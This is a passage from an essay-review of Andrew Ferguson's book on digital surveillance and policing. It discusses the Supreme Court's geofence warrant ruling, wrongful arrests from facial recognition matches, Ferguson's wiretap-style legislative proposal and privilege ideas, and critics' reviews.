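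Gorsuch would have dropped the expectation-of-privacy test. He asked instead whether the records were Chatrie's "papers" or "effects" and concluded that they were effects, partly because Google's terms called them the user's information and let him edit or delete them. Police searched them, he wrote, when they "compelled Google to rummage through Mr. Chatrie's data". Ferguson also uses the word "rummage", but Gorsuch used it in an argument about property. His approach could protect a lot of data on company servers. It also gives weight to terms of service, which companies write and can change.

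In the main dissent, Alito called the ruling an advisory opinion because it was very unlikely to help Chatrie and Google had already stopped storing the data on its servers. Clarence Thomas joined only that part. Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Alito on the Fourth Amendment question. They thought Chatrie had traded his location for a service, much as Miller had given information about his finances to his bank, and that a record of two hours around a public place was nothing like the long one in *Carpenter*.

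Writing for himself, Alito then asked where the new protection would stop. Bank records can show payments to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, yet the Fourth Amendment still doesn't require police to get a warrant for them. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and warned that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance". Ferguson would presumably welcome that, but Alito's question is fair and Kagan did not answer it.

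The Court left the federal appeals court to decide whether, at each of Google's three steps, police had probable cause and the warrant was specific enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the second and third steps unconstitutional straight away. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, and gave no criteria. Three of the nine phones they chose led them to sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson's objection resembles Ferguson's complaint about warrants in general, because a single signature had let police make the important decisions themselves.

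Chatrie may not benefit from his victory. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that courts will almost certainly apply the good-faith rule from *Leon* and admit the evidence. According to Alito, that evidence could include Chatrie's confession and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller.

Ferguson predicted in the spring that the Court would "probably take the half measure" of requiring a warrant, and it did require one. The justices did not say what a valid geofence warrant would look like, or whether one is possible. Because Ferguson thinks warrants are too easy to get, those questions matter at least as much to his argument as whether police need one. Kagan's reasoning went further than "half measure" suggests, since she refused to exempt short searches or features that users switch on themselves.

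Ferguson also expected the case to affect other kinds of revealing data, and the UNC School of Government analysis partly supports this. Police would now normally need a warrant for location data from an app such as Starbucks's. The ruling also casts doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally, although it does not settle whether police may demand the names of everyone who searched for a phrase. The ruling does little for the couple in Ferguson's example, because their state's abortion ban would give police grounds for the warrant they would need to get the location records.

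Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without legislation the decision may prove to be the peak of digital privacy protection rather than the minimum. Data brokers are one reason to take the warning seriously. Kagan wrote about records that police demand from a company and did not discuss the location data that police can buy from brokers.

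## The statutes and public action he proposes, and what reviewers said

Ferguson's chapter on "praxis" deals with faults that a better reading of the Fourth Amendment would mostly not fix. Police can get their data lawfully and still arrest the wrong person, or spend their budget on a product that doesn't work. In slides for a Privacy Week talk in New Zealand, Ferguson (2026) sorts these faults into four problems, which he labels pilot, profit, probability and pressure.

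Many police departments first acquire a surveillance technology through a pilot scheme, often with no public vote. Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, gives the example of Baltimore, where police tested camera planes while already under a federal agreement to reform the department. Community groups later sued over the planes and won. The United States has almost 18,000 police agencies, but by August 2020 only fourteen local governments had passed laws to oversee surveillance technology.

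The profit problem comes from the companies that supply police technology. Ferguson told Carroll that a police chief is not a data scientist and so depends on the company that built the system. A publicly traded company such as Axon, which sells equipment and software to police, has to consider its shareholders, who may want something different from what the city needs.

Even accurate data can mislead. Ferguson describes a young man whose brother was involved in crime and who appeared in videos with friends acting tough. Police arrested him along with the others, and he spent more than a year locked up, as Rawles recalled in her interview. The videos proved that he knew these people, but not that he had done anything wrong.

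### Facial recognition

A facial recognition search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera. The software measures distances between features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and compares them with a database of police or driving licence photographs. It returns between six and a hundred candidates, depending on the settings. A detective who asks for ten candidates therefore gets at least nine innocent people, or ten if the culprit is not in the database.

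The first candidate might score 95 percent and the second 93. Ferguson doubts that most detectives know what those numbers mean and thinks it's unfair to expect them to. The defence usually doesn't see the rest of the list. In many cases prosecutors don't even have to disclose that police used the software.

In *Incriminating Ourselves* (2026), a review of the book for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, J. B. Branch recounts that Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail, accused of shoplifting because of a false match, though he was about 30 miles away at the time. Christopher Gatlin was in jail for 17 months over an assault he did not commit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

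Counts of these false arrests vary. The Federation found at least nine as of March 2026, mostly of Black people, and Ferguson gave Carroll the same number. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists a Ms. Williams and at least thirteen others, including Parks. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also put the total at over a dozen. At least fourteen is a reasonable current figure, though probably too low, because defendants who never learn about the search cannot report it. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police run.

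In several recent cases, police are accused of ending their investigation once they had a facial recognition match. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, covers a suit by a woman who spent six months in jail. She alleges that North Dakota police treated the match as probable cause with no other evidence to support it. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey makes the same criticism of Jacksonville officers.

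Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the case when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio still has to prove his allegations, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling. His complaint says that police arrested him even though the department's own policy treated a match as only a lead.

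### Rules like those for wiretaps

Ferguson's main proposal for legislatures is WALL, short for "Wiretap Act Like Law". Since 1968, the federal Wiretap Act has let police listen to private conversations, but only under stricter rules than those for an ordinary search. They must be investigating one of the more serious crimes. A judge has to approve the wiretap, and the application must explain why other methods have failed or would not work. Officers have to limit how much irrelevant conversation they pick up and report back to the judge. Ferguson thinks Americans have lived fairly comfortably with this very invasive power because of those rules, and he would apply similar ones to newer tools.

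In his 2021 article, Ferguson would require a detective who wants to run a suspect's face through a database to show first that the crime is a serious violent felony. If a shop camera filmed a stranger stabbing a cashier, the crime would qualify. Shoplifting and cheque fraud would not, and under this rule police could not have run the searches that led them to Parks and Osorio.

The detective would then swear to a judge that she has probable cause to believe that the crime took place and that the database will help to solve it. The second part may be easy to show, because a state's driving licence database has a photograph of most adults and so probably includes the attacker.

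She would also have to explain what else she had tried, such as questioning witnesses or tracing the man's payment card. Ferguson says this requirement is one reason wiretaps are relatively rare.

Limits on what police keep are harder to adapt. Officers listening to a mob boss's calls are supposed to leave out those of his teenage children. The equivalent here might be to delete the nine candidates the detective rejects. But one of them could be the real attacker, and the man she arrests would need the list to argue that. It would be better for the court to keep the full list under seal and let the defence see it.

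Finally, the detective would tell the judge what she had found. This would give defence lawyers a record to challenge and let the public learn how often police use the technology.

WALL would have protected Parks, but it might not have helped Gatlin, because he was accused of a brutal assault and a judge would approve a search in a case that serious. The mistake in cases like his comes after the search, when police accept the match without checking it. A statute could address this directly by requiring independent evidence before an arrest and making police disclose the whole candidate list. Those two rules might prevent more false arrests than requiring a judge's approval would.

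Ferguson told Rawles that Massachusetts has "kind of adopted a loose version" of this procedure and that it had worked fine, though he gave no figures. The state's 2020 law requires a court order for most facial recognition searches, but police need only reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation. The Supreme Court found much the same standard too low in *Carpenter*.

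For cameras and plate readers that run all day, Ferguson would instead regulate the use of the recordings, because police cannot have probable cause against everyone who passes. Police could keep a database of licence plates, for example, but would need a warrant to search it for a getaway car. They could no longer browse the data in the hope of finding something suspicious, and Ferguson accepts that this would almost entirely rule out general surveillance.

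Ferguson would treat doorbell video in much the same way. Police would need to meet a higher standard than for an ordinary warrant, show that they could not get the evidence elsewhere, and ignore whatever else the camera had recorded.

The Wiretap Act is an imperfect model. Ferguson acknowledges that its use keeps expanding and that approval has become routine. The requirement of a serious crime also depends on what legislators consider serious. A state that bans abortion could list it as a serious crime, and police could then use WALL to investigate the couple in Ferguson's opening example.

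WALL would also do little if police could buy the same data from a broker. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close much of that gap by barring agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not. It had not become law when Ferguson spoke to The Record in spring 2026, and he told Carroll that getting anything through Congress is difficult.

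That difficulty is also why his proposals cover police and prosecutors rather than the companies that collect the data. He thinks a general privacy law is "critically important", but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass one. He hopes a narrower bill could attract both parties. Gun owners have long opposed a federal list of who owns guns, and Ferguson points out that a license plate reader outside a gun show can now produce something close to such a list.

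### Data that no warrant could reach

In his slides, Ferguson describes WALL as the "weak" option. The strong option is a ban on any use of some kinds of data, modelled on the privileges that protect certain conversations. A prosecutor generally can't use what a client tells a lawyer, or what one spouse confides to the other, even if it is a confession. These privileges let some guilty people escape because protecting marriage and legal advice is considered more important than convicting them.

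One of Ferguson's students gave him the idea of extending privilege to devices when she said in class that she felt she was always having a conversation with her phone and asked it things she would be embarrassed to ask her friends. Ferguson suggests that states, which can create their own privileges, might protect heartbeat data from a pacemaker and conversations with AI chatbots that people use for mental health support.

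Ferguson admits that such a privilege would prevent some convictions, possibly including the one in the pacemaker case. Nobody has estimated how many, and the number would depend heavily on what legislators chose to protect. The book includes killers who asked Google how to hide a body. A privilege for everything people ask their phones would cover those searches, and the same question typed into a chatbot would be just as hard to exclude from the privilege. A privilege limited to medical data and mental health conversations would prevent far fewer convictions, but courts would still have to decide when a chat counts as therapy.

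A heartbeat also fits the privilege model poorly. Privileges exist so that people will speak freely, but a man with a pacemaker can't choose what his doctor learns from his heartbeat. The better argument for a privilege is that he should not have to choose between his health and his legal safety. A privilege would also allow alibis like the Fitbit one, since its holder can usually waive it.

In his 2021 article, Ferguson went further and suggested that legislatures could bar police from obtaining private digital papers, and perhaps data from smart home devices, even with a warrant. He relied on *Entick v. Carrington* and called his suggestion "radically privacy-protective". It would protect the couple in his abortion example better than WALL would, at least where the evidence is their own searches and messages. He left open exactly which data legislators should protect.

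### The tyrant test

In the 2021 article, Ferguson criticizes three common attitudes to police technology. People who trust the police let them buy what they like and hope they use it well. Others see every new tool as a trap that police will use against poor people and racial minorities, and want to ban it. Technocrats rely on audits and written policies, which he thinks are too weak when police hold most of the power.

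Ferguson would instead start from the assumption that a tyrant will control the technology. Anyone proposing a new tool would have to show that enough people outside the police could stop its abuse. A legislature would have to authorize the tool first, and police would have to follow published rules and submit to audits. Judges would approve individual uses. People whom police had wronged could sue, with their legal fees covered if necessary, and officers would have fewer immunities than they do now.

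In his most unusual proposal, Ferguson imagines a local panel like a grand jury. Its 23 residents, chosen by lottery and advised by lawyers and technical experts, could approve or reject a technology for their own area, so one neighbourhood might accept a camera network that the next one refuses. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission already does something similar for a whole city, but with appointed members.

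Ferguson takes this division of power from the American founders, who feared a strong central government, and from the abolitionists, whom Southern authorities searched in order to silence them. He concedes that the Constitution is an awkward model for people it left out. In the article, he also agrees with the complaint that so many checks would slow police down and lead to lawsuits, but says the checks are worth those drawbacks.

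By the time he wrote the book, Ferguson had extended the test from police equipment to consumer products. He writes in the introduction that technology that fails the test "should not be sold or used". He also sees no reason for companies to keep sensor data or for anyone but the user to access it.

This is in tension with his decision to leave data collection out of his main bill. A tyrant might ignore WALL or get a friendly legislature to repeal it, and the records would still be on the companies' servers. When Google moved location records onto users' phones, it did more to end geofence searches of its records than a warrant rule could have. If people should assume the worst about government, limits on what companies keep seem at least as important as limits on what police may ask for.

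### Advice to individuals

Ferguson's slides list six things people can do: see the trap, strengthen community, sabotage their data, support secure devices, select representatives and support journalism. The most practical is sabotage, which includes using several email addresses and turning off location tracking. He also suggests asking whether each device is worth having. He considers Google Maps worthwhile but not a doorbell camera, and he suspects that most cats don't need a camera watching them.

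Ferguson distrusts individual solutions because no customer can negotiate with Amazon or the FBI. Rawles gave him a good example of how little avoiding voice assistants achieves. She has never owned an Amazon Echo and doesn't use Siri, but when a university asked her to prove that she had been living in Wisconsin, she could easily do so with her Amazon delivery records.

Residents have more power when they act together. In Madison, people have gone to city council meetings to demand the removal of Flock's licence plate readers, and some of the cameras have come down. Chicago has long debated whether its gunshot sensors were worth the money. Ferguson welcomes these debates and wants a national one, though he might not get the result he hopes for, since some communities may decide they want the cameras.

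### Reviews

The published response has been mostly favourable. In January 2026, Publishers Weekly called the book "illuminating" and an "urgent warning". Daniel Solove, who is Ferguson's colleague and so not a detached critic, called it "wonderful" on TeachPrivacy's website.

Branch, who has worked on criminal justice and technology policy for more than a decade, wrote the most useful review. He admires Ferguson's stories, such as the one about Melvin Thomas, who allegedly carried his phone while stealing construction equipment, looked up what the equipment was worth, and later photographed himself with stacks of cash. He also thinks Ferguson explains constitutional law clearly without oversimplifying it and treats the benefits of the technology fairly.

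Branch first criticizes Ferguson for relying on judges without saying enough about how they will learn to understand the technology. This is fair, because under WALL, magistrates without law degrees would have to make harder decisions than they do now, and Ferguson proposes expert advice for his panels of residents but not for judges. A requirement to consider other methods first would give a judge something concrete to ask about, but it would not help her decide how far to trust a 95 percent match.

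He also wants step-by-step advice on things like privacy settings and getting data brokers to delete records, and calls its absence the book's most notable missed opportunity. Ferguson would answer that such advice makes a political problem look like a personal one. But he already tells readers to sabotage their data, so he could have added a few pages on how to do it properly without weakening his case for new laws.

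The one hostile review is *Book Reviewed* (2026), a two-star post on a personal blog. The reviewer objects that police already get device data with warrants or as state law allows, and that defence lawyers can challenge illegal searches. Ferguson would answer that these warrants are too easy to get and that the good-faith rule defeats many challenges. The reviewer wrongly says that Ferguson doesn't suggest how to write new laws; Ferguson devotes a chapter to it.

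The post makes a better point about laws going out of date, citing texting bans that don't account well for drivers who use their phones for directions. A statute that named today's devices would also go out of date. WALL is less likely to, because its rules concern how police justify and limit a search and could apply to devices not yet invented. Someone would still have to decide which new tools are invasive enough to need those rules.
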